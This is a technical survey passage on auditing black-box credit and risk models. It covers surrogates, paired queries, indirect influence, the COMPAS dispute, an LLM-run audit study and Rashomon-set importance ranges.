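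No independent replication of either study seems to have appeared by December 2026. The closest newer work, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), instead builds a small model of about 181 million parameters specifically to attribute other models' outputs to sentences in the prompt. It tests this model on Llama 3.1-8B, Gemma 2-9B and GPT-4o mini.

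## What surrogates and direct queries reveal about the target

Without the lender's outputs, the regulator can only build a stand-in and hope that it agrees with the lender's model. If she can get the lender's scores for some applicants, she can train a surrogate to reproduce them and measure how closely it does. This lets her test premise 1 instead of assuming it. If she can also submit applicants she makes up, she can test the lender's model directly and may not need a stand-in.

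### Fitting a surrogate to the target's scores

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, designed a method for auditors who have a file of a model's past scores but can't query the model. Applied to credit, it works like this:

1. Collect the applicants' features, the lender's score for each applicant, and a record of who later defaulted.
2. Check whether the scores rise in step with actual default rates, and rescale them if they don't.
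3. Train a surrogate to predict the lender's scores, by making the average squared difference between its scores and the lender's as small as possible.
4. Train an outcome model of the same type, on the same applicants, to predict the actual defaults.
5. Compare the two models feature by feature.

Both models are additive, meaning each sums one curve per feature and sometimes extra terms for pairs of features. The auditor can therefore subtract one model's curve for postcode from the other's. A clear difference suggests the lender's scores vary with postcode more, or less, than defaults do. On loans from LendingClub, for instance, having a mortgage in 2007–2008 raised the actual risk of default much more than it raised the company's risk score. Tan and colleagues suggest the company was slow to update its model during the housing crisis.

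The outcome model is trained without the lender's scores, so it is an independent model like the one the regulator started with. One of the paper's tests compared a surrogate and an outcome model on data from the Chicago Police Department. The department published 16 features of people it had arrested, together with a score for their risk of involvement in a shooting, and said that the score used only eight of the features. The surrogate gave importance to those eight and none to the others. The outcome model also gave importance to the other eight, which include race and sex. An auditor who had explained only an independent model could have accused the police of using features that, by their own account, their model never received.

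A surrogate is only worth explaining if it matches the target, and on COMPAS, the proprietary reoffending score, the match was poor. The surrogates were typically off by 2 points on a scale of 1 to 10. If the scores were spread evenly over that scale, a surrogate with this error would explain only about half of their variation. A linear model, additive models and a random forest all did about equally badly, and 3,000 extra defendants reduced the error only from 2.00 to 1.98, so the poor match was evidently not due to inflexible models or too little data.

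The likelier problem is that COMPAS uses features missing from the public data. Tan and colleagues propose a test for this. If a missing feature affects both the target's scores and the actual outcomes, the surrogate and the outcome model should make their largest errors about the same people. The correlation between the two sets of errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores they studied. The test can't detect a missing feature that doesn't help to predict outcomes, so a lender's model could penalise people for something irrelevant to repayment and still pass.

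### Where a good average match breaks down

A surrogate's fidelity is the share of cases in which it gives the same label as the target or, for scores, its typical error or R² (the share of the variation in the target's scores that it reproduces). These measures all average over cases, so they can hide poor agreement within a group. If a tenth of a lender's applicants live in one district, a surrogate could match the lender's decisions for only 75% of them and 97% of everyone else, and still have about 95% fidelity overall. The overall figure would be badly misleading if complaints from that district had prompted the audit.

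Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured such gaps on four datasets. They explained neural networks and logistic regressions with LIME and SHAP, and with two surrogates that cover the whole dataset, an additive model and a small decision tree. Overall fidelity was above 84%. For the neural networks, the group with the worst match fell below the overall figure by this many percentage points:

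| Prediction | Groups compared | LIME | Additive surrogate | Tree surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Sex | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 21.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending | Race (two groups) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The gaps were usually much smaller when the target was a logistic regression. SHAP had no gap when it used every feature, because its attributions then add up exactly to the model's output, but gaps appeared when it was limited to a few features. The worst-matched group was not always the smallest, so an auditor can't identify it from group sizes alone.

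Errors in one group matter even more if the auditor uses the surrogate to judge discrimination. Suppose the lender approves 70% of applicants from low-default areas and 50% of those from high-default areas, while a surrogate approves 66% and 56%. The gap is 20 points for the lender but only 10 for the surrogate. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the error in the gap equals the difference between the surrogate's average errors in the two groups, here −4 − 6 = −10 points. If 60% of applicants live in low-default areas, both models approve 62% of applicants overall, so the auditor could not detect the problem from the overall approval rate.

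They also tried to train fairer surrogates. For neural networks, the gaps narrowed on three of the four datasets when they gave extra weight to the cases that LIME's simple formula got wrong. Balancing the groups in the training data did little for the tree surrogates on most of the datasets. The regulator would do better to measure fidelity separately for applicants from the neighbourhoods she is worried about. If fidelity is poor for those applicants, she shouldn't use the surrogate to draw conclusions about them, even if it is good for others.

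### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known attempt to explain a closed model from its outputs is ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Courts in Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS scores in deciding whom to release before trial. ProPublica, a news organisation, obtained the scores through a public records request and matched them with criminal records. It then fitted a logistic regression to predict which of 6,172 defendants COMPAS had rated as medium or high risk. Since the regression learned from the target's own labels, it is a surrogate. Some of its weights, in log-odds, were:

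| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Under 25 (compared with 25 to 45) | 1.308 |
| Over 45 (compared with 25 to 45) | −1.356 |
| Reoffended within two years | 0.686 |
| Black (compared with white) | 0.477 |
| Each prior offence | 0.269 |

ProPublica concluded that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, even after adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and later offences. The weights give this figure for a man between 25 and 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and doesn't reoffend. His chance of a higher score is 26% if he is black and 18% if he is white. With ten prior offences, the chances are 84% and 76%, so the black defendant's is only 10% higher than the white defendant's.

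Race can't be a direct input to COMPAS, because ProPublica reports that the company derives its scores from 137 questions and race isn't among them. The weight on race must come from other information that differs by race, such as answers about jobs and education, which ProPublica didn't have. Reoffending in the following two years also has a weight in the table without being an input, since COMPAS could not have known who would reoffend, and its weight is larger than that of race. ProPublica included reoffending as a control, but it would be plainly wrong to read its weight as evidence that COMPAS uses it.

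Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, disputed the finding on other grounds. The COMPAS guide gives a formula in which the score changes by the same amount for every year of age. They tested this by finding the lowest raw score at each age, which should belong to someone with no criminal record or other risk factors, so that only age affects it. If the formula were right, these minimum scores would lie on a straight line. Instead, they fell by 0.056 a year up to the age of 33, by 0.032 a year up to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

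They argue that ProPublica's regression can't be trusted about race, because it assumed a straight line for age, and race and age are correlated in these data. But the regression put defendants into three age bands, as the table shows, which allow the effect of age to bend. A weaker version of the objection holds, because the bands treat everyone from 25 to 45 alike, while the reconstructed effect of age falls by about 0.8 points over those years. If black defendants in this band tend to be younger, the regression will attribute some of the effect of age to race.

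Rudin and colleagues also argue that race hardly improves the prediction of COMPAS scores. After subtracting the effect of age, they fitted four types of model to each of two COMPAS scores, with and without race as an input. Including race reduced the typical error every time, but only by 1.5% to 3%. They hypothesise that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once one accounts for age and criminal history.

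That doesn't necessarily follow, because a feature can have a noticeable effect and still add little accuracy. For the general score, the reduction in error is about what we would see if black defendants scored 0.2 points higher than otherwise similar defendants. (This assumes that half of defendants are black and that race is unrelated to the other features.) By the paper's estimate, being three or four years younger raises the score of a defendant in his twenties by the same amount. Readers may disagree about whether an effect of that size is weak.

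The most serious objection to all of these surrogates is that they were built without some of the answers that feed into COMPAS scores. Neither ProPublica nor Rudin and colleagues had any of the 12 answers about work and education or the 10 about drugs. If age stands in for these missing answers, for example, a surrogate's age curve will be wrong. Rudin and colleagues make this criticism of earlier attempts to model COMPAS with ProPublica's data, including one that used additive models. Their own method looks at the lowest scores to try to avoid this problem, but they admit that only the makers of COMPAS can check its assumptions.

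Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, disputed both analyses. It replied to Rudin and colleagues that the formula in its guide was an informal description for practitioners, and that their test for any remaining effect of age still included a closely related feature, age at first arrest. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) answered the first point with "It is an equation!" and said they had found no dependence on age at first arrest.

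The company also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. Using charges, they had found surprisingly little connection between the general score and criminal history. When they repeated the analysis with arrests, the relationship was clearer. A regulator could make the same mistake by using, for example, an applicant's current debts when the lender uses the highest debts of the past year.

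Despite the dispute, ProPublica's regression still shows that black defendants got higher scores than white defendants of the same age band and recorded history, but it can't show which answers caused this. ProPublica's other main finding needs no surrogate, because it comes from comparing scores with outcomes. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. (Rudin and colleagues object that this comparison doesn't adjust for age or criminal history.) To learn what COMPAS relies on, the researchers would have had to submit the same questionnaire twice with one answer changed, which they had no way to do.

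### Changing a feature and observing the output

An auditor who can query the target can run this test by submitting the same applicant twice, changing only the postcode. If the scores differ, the model uses postcode, provided that it always gives the same score to the same input. No explanation of a stand-in can establish this. Permutation importance and interventional SHAP apply the same idea systematically and, like the simple test, can create unrealistic applicants.

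If the lender returns only decisions, the auditor has to find two applicants who differ only in postcode and get different decisions. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) calls this a responsive pair and works out how many random pairs an auditor needs to check. If 1% of all possible pairs are responsive, checking 299 gives her a 95% chance of finding at least one. If none of the 299 is responsive, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all possible pairs are. She still can't rule out that postcode affects the scores, because a feature can change scores without changing any decision, as home ownership did in an earlier example.

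Paired tests also miss proxies. In redlining, for example, lenders didn't consider race but refused people from certain areas, where most residents were black, so changing an applicant's race would have had no effect. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to measure this kind of influence. The method alters all the other features just enough that no single one can be used to guess the feature in question, then runs the target on the altered data without retraining it.

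Suppose the regulator wants to know how far the lender's decisions depend on whether an applicant lives in a high-default area, directly or through other features. The median income is £40,000 in low-default areas and £28,000 in high-default areas. The method gives the median applicant in both areas the midpoint, £34,000. It does the same at every other rank, so the top tenth of earners in one area end up with the same incomes as the top tenth in the other. Income can then no longer be used to predict the area, but people keep their rank among their neighbours. After doing this for every feature, the regulator measures how much less accurate the lender's model is on the altered data. If she doesn't know who defaulted, she can instead count how many decisions changed.

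In an artificial example, Adler and colleagues gave a decision tree three features that carry the same information: a number, its double and its negative. The tree used only the first, and a direct test assigned all the importance to it. Under the new method, however, removing any one of the three reduced accuracy from 100% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

Like conditional SHAP, the method therefore can't show the regulator whether the lender's model receives postcodes. It measures how much the decisions depend on information that postcodes also carry. It may underestimate this dependence because it alters each feature separately, and two altered features together might still reveal the area.

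Adler and colleagues also compared their rankings with direct importance, which they estimated from decision trees trained to copy each model. The rank correlation over three datasets was 0.41, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.66. They call this a close match, but it is low enough that an auditor interested in both direct and indirect influence should run both tests.

### Letting a language model do the querying

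In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra decide which queries to run. They trained four types of model on data from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients, to predict either death or a combination of death and dependency. They then made three flawed copies of each of the eight models. One copy underestimated the risk for a particular group of patients, another reversed the effect of an established risk factor, and the third had an abrupt jump in risk at an arbitrary value, such as a certain age.

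GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could see only their predictions for inputs it chose, and it wasn't told which models had flaws. A typical audit took 16 minutes. At the end of each audit, GPT-6 Astra had to supply a surrogate and a list of problems in a form a program could check.

The surrogates matched the models closely, with an average R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a simpler formula that an analyst would typically fit. The median length was 128 terms for the surrogates and 42 for the simpler formula, both too long for a doctor to take in at a glance. The match was worst for neural networks, with an R² of 0.941. For two of these networks, seeing the internal weights raised R² only from 0.947 to 0.951.

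Even an R² this high doesn't guarantee that a surrogate has captured a serious flaw. Suppose a model's log-odds have a variance of 2, and a flaw lowers them by 1 for a tenth of patients, which turns a risk of 50% into 27%. A surrogate that missed only this flaw would still have an R² of about 0.955, so an auditor has to look for such groups separately.

GPT-6 Astra identified the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits of flawed models. All three failures were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. Because the three audits of each model always agreed, the effective sample size is 24 models, which gives a 95% interval of 80% to 99% for the detection rate.

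A script written by Liu and Yang found all 24 flaws. The comparison favours the script, since they knew what kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors. But the language model had help too. Its instructions named the three kinds of problem, and its ability to find other kinds was not tested here. An auditor who suspects one specific flaw, such as reliance on postcode, probably needs only a script.

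False alarms were the main weakness. GPT-6 Astra reported 1,132 problems, of which a program could check 1,089 against the audited model. The results were:

| Result of the check | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Present in the model, but smaller than the threshold | 412 | 38% |
| True only for some patients | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

The threshold was a change of 0.25 in log-odds. Nearly all of the problems below it were small steps in models whose outputs change in steps, so most of the failed reports were true but trivial. However, Liu and Yang devised the categories of failure after seeing the results, and a report could count as "present" no matter how small the effect was.

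Reading only the top of each list doesn't solve this, because an auditor doesn't know in advance whether a model is flawed. GPT-6 Astra put the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 audits that found it, but it also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of clean models. The top problem passed the check in only 6 of those 21. In another 11, Liu and Yang's program could not find the problem in the model, though it may have held for the particular patient profile that GPT-6 Astra had made up. If a regulator learns from a language model that the lender penalises certain postcodes, she should run the paired test herself before repeating the claim. This takes little extra work, since the language model needed the same access.

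### Explanations that the lender supplies

The lender might also offer to explain its own decisions. For an auditor who wants to know whether a model uses a certain feature, Yadav and colleagues find that how much work this saves depends on the kind of explanation.

The most helpful kind is a counterfactual, which they define as the nearest input that would get the opposite decision. Take the earlier points formula, which adds 2 for each thousand pounds of income and subtracts 10 for each percentage point of the area's default rate, and suppose the pass mark is 600. For an applicant who scores 570, the counterfactual is someone who earns about £580 more and lives where the default rate is 2.9 points lower. These changes, 0.58 and 2.9, are in the same ratio as the weights, 2 and 10. This happens with any linear model, because the shortest route to the pass mark changes each feature in proportion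 to its weight. If the counterfactual had left the default rate unchanged, the weight on that rate would have to be zero. A single truthful counterfactual is therefore enough to tell whether a linear model uses the feature.

For a decision tree, the lender could reveal the path of questions that led to each decision. The auditor keeps submitting new cases until postcode appears on a path or she has seen the whole tree. In the worst case she needs about as many queries as the tree has nodes, but usually far fewer. On credit-default data, a tree with 1,030 nodes revealed its use of sex after 54 queries on average, compared with 905 for random testing without explanations. (The method assumes that every question in the tree matters. A tree can also ask about postcode and then give the same answer either way.)

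Anchors are less reliable. An anchor is a range of feature values within which the decision stays the same, such as "income below £25,000 and more than two missed payments". In the worst case, anchors don't reduce the number of queries the auditor needs, because the lender can truthfully choose ranges that reveal almost nothing new. With more typical anchors on census data, she needed less than half as many queries to learn a linear model to the same accuracy.

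All these reductions in work depend on the lender's honesty, and a lender can make its explanations misleading. Yadav and colleagues point out that if the lender answers every query from a model other than the one it really uses, no analysis of the answers can expose this. They suggest that a trusted third party should hold the real model and answer the queries. If the decisions are genuine and only the explanations are suspect, the auditor can check the explanations, but this may add more work than the explanations remove. Their formula requires about 18,400 cases to verify an anchor's stated accuracy to within 1 percentage point with 95% confidence. She would learn more about postcode, with much less work, from the 299 random pairs in the earlier test.

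People who can't submit queries are in a worse position. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers a group of applicants who pool the decisions and explanations they have received. Each explanation consists of a simple rule and a region around the applicant where the rule is supposed to hold. To check an explanation, the group needs other applicants in the same region to see how often the rule predicts their decisions correctly.

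The smaller the region, the more data this takes. A pool of 10,000 decisions will include about ten people to check the rule against if the region covers one applicant in 1,000, but probably nobody if it covers one in a million. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the amount of data needed grows roughly in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest regions, whatever method the group uses.

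They also show that regions can be extremely small when there are many features. In one artificial example, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. With 20 features, a linear rule for a point on the outer sphere either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers less than one case in a billion. Real loan records may not be this difficult, and they think it may be possible to check anchors for tables with few features. There is less reason to expect this for a credit model with 500 features. They treat passing the check as a minimum requirement, because an explanation that passes could still mislead people in other ways.

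These results don't cover SHAP, which gives neither a region nor a rule, so the regulator can't use them to work out how much data she would need to verify the lender's SHAP report. If she can query the lender's model, she can compute the SHAP values herself and compare them with the report.

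## Conclusions that hold for every accurate model

A regulator who can't query the lender's model has to choose a stand-in, and the lender can always reply that a different stand-in would have ranked postcode lower. She can respond by studying many accurate models and reporting only the conclusions they share. If every accurate model relies on postcode, and the lender's model is accurate, then the lender's model relies on postcode. This replaces premise 2 with a claim about the whole Rashomon set (the models whose loss is close to the best). She can check that claim on her own records, but it is harder to check whether the lender's model belongs to the set.

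### The range of importance across accurate models

Fisher and colleagues propose a measure called model class reliance. It is the range, over the Rashomon set, of their ratio *MR* (the loss after shuffling a feature divided by the loss before):

$$\Bigl[\min_{f \in \mathcal{R}_\varepsilon} MR(f),\ \max_{f \in \mathcal{R}_\varepsilon} MR(f)\Bigr]$$

If the lower end of the range is well above 1, every accurate model in the class relies on the feature. If the upper end is close to 1, none of them relies on it much. If the range runs from near 1 to a large value, the data don't determine whether an accurate model relies on the feature.

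Suppose the regulator wants to predict how far borrowers fall behind on payments. She has the default rate in the applicant's area ($x_1$), the area's unemployment rate ($x_2$) and the applicant's own debts ($x_3$), each measured in standard deviations from its mean. The two area features have a correlation of 0.95, and debts are unrelated to both. The best linear model is $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 0.5x_3$, with a mean squared error of 1. She accepts any linear model whose error is at most 0.01 higher.

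| Feature | Weight in the best model | Weights in accurate models | Model class reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area default rate | 0.5 | 0.18 to 0.82 | 1.07 to 2.29 |
| Area unemployment | 0.5 | 0.18 to 0.82 | 1.07 to 2.29 |
| Both area features together | 1.0 | 0.90 to 1.10 | 2.74 to 3.13 |
| Own debts | 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 1.40 to 1.59 |

The area default rate can matter more than four times as much in one accurate model as in another. Moving 0.3 of weight from one area feature to the other adds only 0.009 to the error, because the two features are nearly equal for almost everyone. Adding 0.3 to the weight on debts would add 0.09 to the error.

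Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, give a formula for such ranges. For linear models with standardised features, let $w^*$ be the best weights, $\Sigma$ the features' correlation matrix and ε the extra error allowed. Any weighted sum $a^\top w$ of the model's weights then lies within

$$a^\top w^* \pm \sqrt{\varepsilon\, a^\top \Sigma^{-1} a}$$

For the weight on $x_1$ alone, $a^\top \Sigma^{-1} a$ is 1/(1 − 0.95²), about 10.3, so the range is 0.5 ± 0.32. For the total weight on the two area features, the same expression is 2/(1 + 0.95), about 1.03, so the range is 1 ± 0.10.

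A conclusion about a group of features can therefore transfer even when conclusions about the individual features can't. The regulator can say that every accurate linear model relies heavily on the two area features together, though she can't tell which one an accurate model uses more. This is useful to her because both features describe where people live. If the correlated pair were postcode and income, she could conclude only that accurate models rely on postcode or income, which would not help her case.

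Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional version, which shuffles a feature only among people who are alike on the other features. In the example, its range for the area default rate is only 1.02 to 1.08, because the unemployment rate carries most of the same information.

### Ranking only the pairs on which models agree

Laberge and colleagues use the same idea to rank features for a single case. They keep a feature only if its attribution has the same sign in every accurate model, and they place one feature above another only if every accurate model ranks them in that order. The resulting partial order avoids the impossibility theorem because it leaves some pairs of features unranked.

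For an applicant who is one standard deviation above average on both area features and two above average on debts, the attribution for the area default rate can be anything from 0.18 to 0.82, and for debts anything from 0.80 to 1.20. These ranges overlap, but every accurate model ranks debts first. A model with the highest allowed weight on the default rate uses up the whole error allowance, so it cannot also have a low weight on debts. Accurate models can rank the two area features in either order.

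In an example from Laberge and colleagues, five neural networks learned a relationship in which two features mattered equally. For the chosen case, four networks ranked the second feature higher, and one, the second most accurate of the five, ranked the first higher. Averaging the attributions ranked the second feature higher, but the partial order left the pair unranked because the networks disagreed. Laberge and colleagues prove that the partial order never contradicts such an average if it covers all the averaged models, so compared with averaging, it only removes claims.

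Requiring all accurate models to agree can remove many claims. For the cheapest house in a set of 1,446, the best model clearly lowered the predicted price for having no garage, but the sign of this effect differed among other models within the error tolerance, so the explanation left out the garage. A wider tolerance removes more claims, and eventually all of them. Laberge and colleagues suggest plotting the number of surviving claims against the tolerance and choosing a point after which it falls only slowly. That is reasonable for describing a dataset, but an auditor should base the tolerance on how inaccurate the target model might be.

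### Rashomon sets that change with the sample

The Rashomon set depends on which records the regulator has. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 random resamples from a set of 124 records and found all the near-optimal models for each, which numbered from ten to over ten thousand. On a scale where 0 means unimportant, one feature's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another. An analyst would conclude from the second resample, but not from the first, that every accurate model relies on the feature.

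Their solution is to combine the resamples. For each one, they calculate the share of near-optimal models in which feature *j* has an importance of at most *k*, and then they average these shares:

$$RID_j(k) = \text{average over resamples of } \frac{\text{number of near-optimal models with importance} \le k}{\text{number of near-optimal models}}$$

Doing this for every *k* gives a full distribution of importance. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) presents this as a remedy for importance scores that can change when an analyst swaps a single record.

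An auditor could be misled by reading the distribution of a feature's importance as a probability. If postcode is important in 90% of near-optimal models, the chance that the lender's model relies on it isn't necessarily 90%, because the lender didn't pick its model at random from the regulator's set. The lender may even have picked a model because its explanation looked harmless. If that model belongs to the set, the importance it gives postcode still lies within the set's full range, so the range is safer evidence about the lender's model than the distribution or its average.

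Donnelly and colleagues want to learn about the process that generated the data. They assume that models close to that process in loss are also close to it in feature importance. This assumption is much like premise 2, with the data-generating process in place of the lender's model. They argue that the assumption is realistic for linear and additive models, among others.

### How many models, and which ones

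Finding every accurate model is rarely possible. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, note that even with ten features and trees four levels deep, there may be over a trillion near-optimal trees. Their method lists the trees from best to worst, so an analyst can stop at any point. They tested how much is lost by stopping early, using 29 datasets and taking the importance scores from the best 10,000 trees as the reference:

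| Agreement with the best 10,000 trees | Best tree only | Best 100 trees |
|---|---|---|
| Top five features (Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8) | 19 datasets | 26 datasets |
| Full ranking (Kendall's tau of at least 0.7) | 5 datasets | 17 datasets |

A hundred trees are usually enough to find the leading features but often too few for the full ranking. The importance measure limits what this means for an audit, because it describes how replaceable a feature is in the data rather than how much any one model uses it. Arslan and colleagues removed a feature and measured how much worse the best trees became without it. In the three-feature example, removing the area default rate raises the error by only 2.4% and removing debts raises it by 25%, although the best model gives the two features equal weight.

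How much near-optimal models agree on the most important features also depends on the software used to train them. In *Equally Good, Yet Different*, Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026) compared AutoGluon and H2O, two programs that train many models automatically, on 28 datasets. For each set of near-optimal models, they found the feature that the largest share of models ranked near the top, and measured how far that share fell short of 100%. With a small tolerance, the shortfall was close to zero for most datasets under AutoGluon and markedly higher under H2O. Part of this gap may come from how importance was measured, because AutoGluon's scores all came from shuffling features, while H2O scored neural networks by their weights.

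A shortfall of zero shows only that all the models agree on one leading feature. Woźnica and colleagues say it leaves no room to choose a model for its explanation, but every model could rank income near the top while the models differed completely on the importance of postcode. A regulator should measure agreement on postcode itself, and use more than one program to build her set of models.

Thackshanaramana offers a cheaper check that needs only a handful of models. For an applicant *x* to whom *k* models give the same label, the reliability score is the average rank correlation between their SHAP attributions $\varphi$ over all pairs:

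$$R(x) = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\rho\bigl(\varphi_{M_i}(x),\,\varphi_{M_j}(x)\bigr)$$

To test it, Thackshanaramana computed the score from four of the five models in the 24-dataset study and checked whether the fifth agreed with them. The fifth model agreed in 89.2% of cases with a score above 0.7, but in only 34.1% of those below 0.5, which the paper calls barely above chance. A low score is therefore a good reason not to report any stand-in's explanation for that applicant.

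A high score is less informative about a lender's model. The fifth model had learned from the same records as the other four and had given the applicant the same label. Four of the five models were also tree ensembles, so when the fifth was a tree ensemble, the other four usually included similar models. A regulator who computed the score from four tree ensembles could get a high value and still know little about a linear scorecard. Thackshanaramana calls the score a heuristic without formal guarantees and warns that its thresholds fit this study's data.

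### Whether the lender's model belongs to the set

A conclusion that holds for every model in the set also holds for the lender's model if that model is in the set. Fisher and colleagues point out that their range requires only that the set contain some model that relies on the feature exactly as much as the lender's model does. Either condition can fail in several ways.

The lender's model may simply be too inaccurate. Suppose its weights are 0.9 and 0.1 on the area features and 0.5 on debts. Its error is only 1.6% above the best, but that is over the 1% limit, and its weight on the area default rate is outside the range in the table. The total weight on the two area features is still 1.0, so the conclusion about the group survives. The regulator can work out how much extra error it would take to make each conclusion false:

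| Conclusion about the lender's model | Smallest extra error at which it could be false |
|---|---|
| It uses the area default rate | 2.4% |
| The area features together contribute more than debts | 12% |
| It uses at least one area feature | 97.5% |

This is more useful than a single tolerance because she can compare the figures with what she knows about the lender. A commercial model could easily be 3% worse than the best one, but it could hardly be twice as bad. She has to make the comparison on her own records, because a lender measures its published accuracy on its own customers.

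The model may also come from a family that the auditor's set doesn't include. Fisher and colleagues simulated this by using linear models when the true relationship was curved. When the curvature was moderate, their 95% intervals still contained the true reliance, while ordinary intervals based on single fitted models had begun to fail. With stronger curvature, both failed. Larger samples generally made the errors worse, because the intervals narrowed around a biased answer. Fisher and colleagues' intervals gave more protection but were typically two to four times as wide as the ordinary ones.

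This is a practical problem in credit. Laberge and colleagues' method covers linear and additive models, kernel regressions (which predict from a case's similarity to reference cases) and random forests. Arslan and colleagues' method covers small trees with yes/no features. Neither covers gradient boosting, which is common in finance, and Fisher and colleagues describe the calculation for neural networks as an open problem. For these types of model, a regulator can train a sample of models but can't be sure the sample includes the extremes.

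If the lender trained its model on different people, even the ideal model for its own customers may fall outside the set. Suppose the true weight on debts is 0.7 among those customers and 0.5 in the regulator's records. The lender's model then has 4% more error on her records than the best model, and its weight on debts is above her range of 0.40 to 0.60.

A similar difficulty arises when the regulator lacks some columns, and *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial remedy. Suppose the missing column records whether an applicant is self-employed. Fixing it at "yes" turns the true relationship into a function of the observed columns alone, and fixing it at "no" gives another. Each predicts less well over the whole population than the full relationship, but if neither is too inaccurate, both belong to a Rashomon set with a wider tolerance.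 The range of importance over this wider set, with allowances for sampling error and for differences between self-employed and other applicants, contains the true importance with high probability.

In tests on four partly artificial datasets, the ranges contained the true importance at least 80% of the time, as intended. But the researchers supplied the correct tolerance and the correct allowance for group differences, and a real analyst has to guess both. The same reasoning should extend to a lender's model that has an extra column, but the regulator would have to guess how well the model predicts when that column is fixed.

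A case study on credit data shows how much the conclusion can depend on the accuracy cutoff. The best model was 71% accurate, and every near-optimal model relied most on the External Risk Estimate, a score that banks often buy from outside agencies. When the researchers included models with 68% accuracy, some didn't need the score at all. They conclude that an unmeasured feature could easily replace it, and the dataset leaves out obvious candidates such as income. A regulator with these records could not assume that a lender who knows applicants' incomes relies on the External Risk Estimate.

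Deliberate bias can put a model outside the set, but a biased model can also stay inside it undetected. Suppose a lender adds 0.5 to the predicted arrears of the 2% of applicants who live in one district, although they repay as well as anyone else. This adds 0.5² × 0.02, or 0.005, to the error, which is half the tolerance. Shuffling the district among applicants doesn't increase the error, because the penalty is just as wrong for the people who receive it afterwards. The model's reliance on the district is therefore exactly 1, which means no reliance. A regulator can't clear a lender of this kind of bias with a measure based on loss, however many models she studies. SHAP would show the penalty, so she should calculate the range of SHAP values instead. A penalty of 1 would add 0.02 to the error and put the model outside the set, so her conclusions might not apply to it.

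Several of these problems disappear if the regulator has the lender's past scores. She can then build the set from surrogates, which predict those scores, instead of from models that predict repayment. It no longer matters whether the lender's model is inaccurate, biased or trained on other people, because it reproduces its own scores perfectly. She still needs a flexible enough class of models and the right columns.

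Fisher and colleagues did this for COMPAS, using the violence scores of 3,373 defendants. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors. Laberge and colleagues used the general score to compare a 22-year-old black man with no prior offences, scored 6 by COMPAS, and a 54-year-old white man with three prior offences, scored 3. In their best model, both age and race helped explain the younger man's higher score. Among all models with a loss up to 2% higher, age always raised his score and always mattered most, while race raised it in some and lowered it in others.

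The disagreement about race shows only that these records don't settle whether COMPAS uses race or its proxies. The agreement about age is weaker than it looks, because the models used only seven features and age could be standing in for missing answers, as in other surrogates for COMPAS. The models' typical error was 2.1 points, almost as large as the 2.4-point difference they predicted between the two men. COMPAS reproduces its own scores without error, so it is far from any model in that set. Laberge and colleagues present the analysis as a proof of concept rather than a finding about COMPAS.

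## Which audit findings another model's explanation can support

The regulator wanted to report that the lender's model relies on postcode. An auditor may want to report several other findings about a feature, and some of them need much less evidence from the target model.

| Finding | What a stand-in's explanation can show | What the auditor still needs from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode carries information about repayment | The finding itself, if the stand-in predicts well on new records | Nothing |
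| The target relies on postcode | An accurate model can rely on it | Two applicants who differ only in postcode and get different outputs |
| The target does not rely on postcode | An accurate model can do without it | Proof that postcode is not an input, or many paired tests that find no effect |
| Postcode ranks above income in the target | The order in one accurate model | Attributions computed on the target |
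| Postcode was the main reason for one refusal | Which reason to test first | The target's outputs for altered copies of that applicant |

The regulator can use her own records to check whether postcode carries information about repayment, because that question is about borrowers. Postcode may predict defaults on its own but add nothing once a model has income and debts, so she has to decide which claim she is testing. Comparing default rates between areas tests whether postcode is predictive on its own. To test whether it adds anything to income and debts, she can retrain her stand-in without postcode and measure how much accuracy it loses.

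A regulator can show that a lender's model relies on postcode by finding two applicants who differ only in postcode and receive different outputs from that model. One such pair doesn't show how much postcode matters overall. Without any outputs from the lender's model, the regulator would have to show that every accurate model relies on postcode and then argue that the lender's model is accurate.

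Even with access to the target model, an auditor can't rank features just by changing them one at a time, because a feature's average rank also depends on how much its value varies among applicants. To rank them, she has to compute attributions on the target model, using a stated method and reference population.

Another model's explanation is weakest as evidence of why the audited model refused a particular person. Even when all five of Thackshanaramana's models gave a case the same label, two models usually differed in at least one of their top three features.

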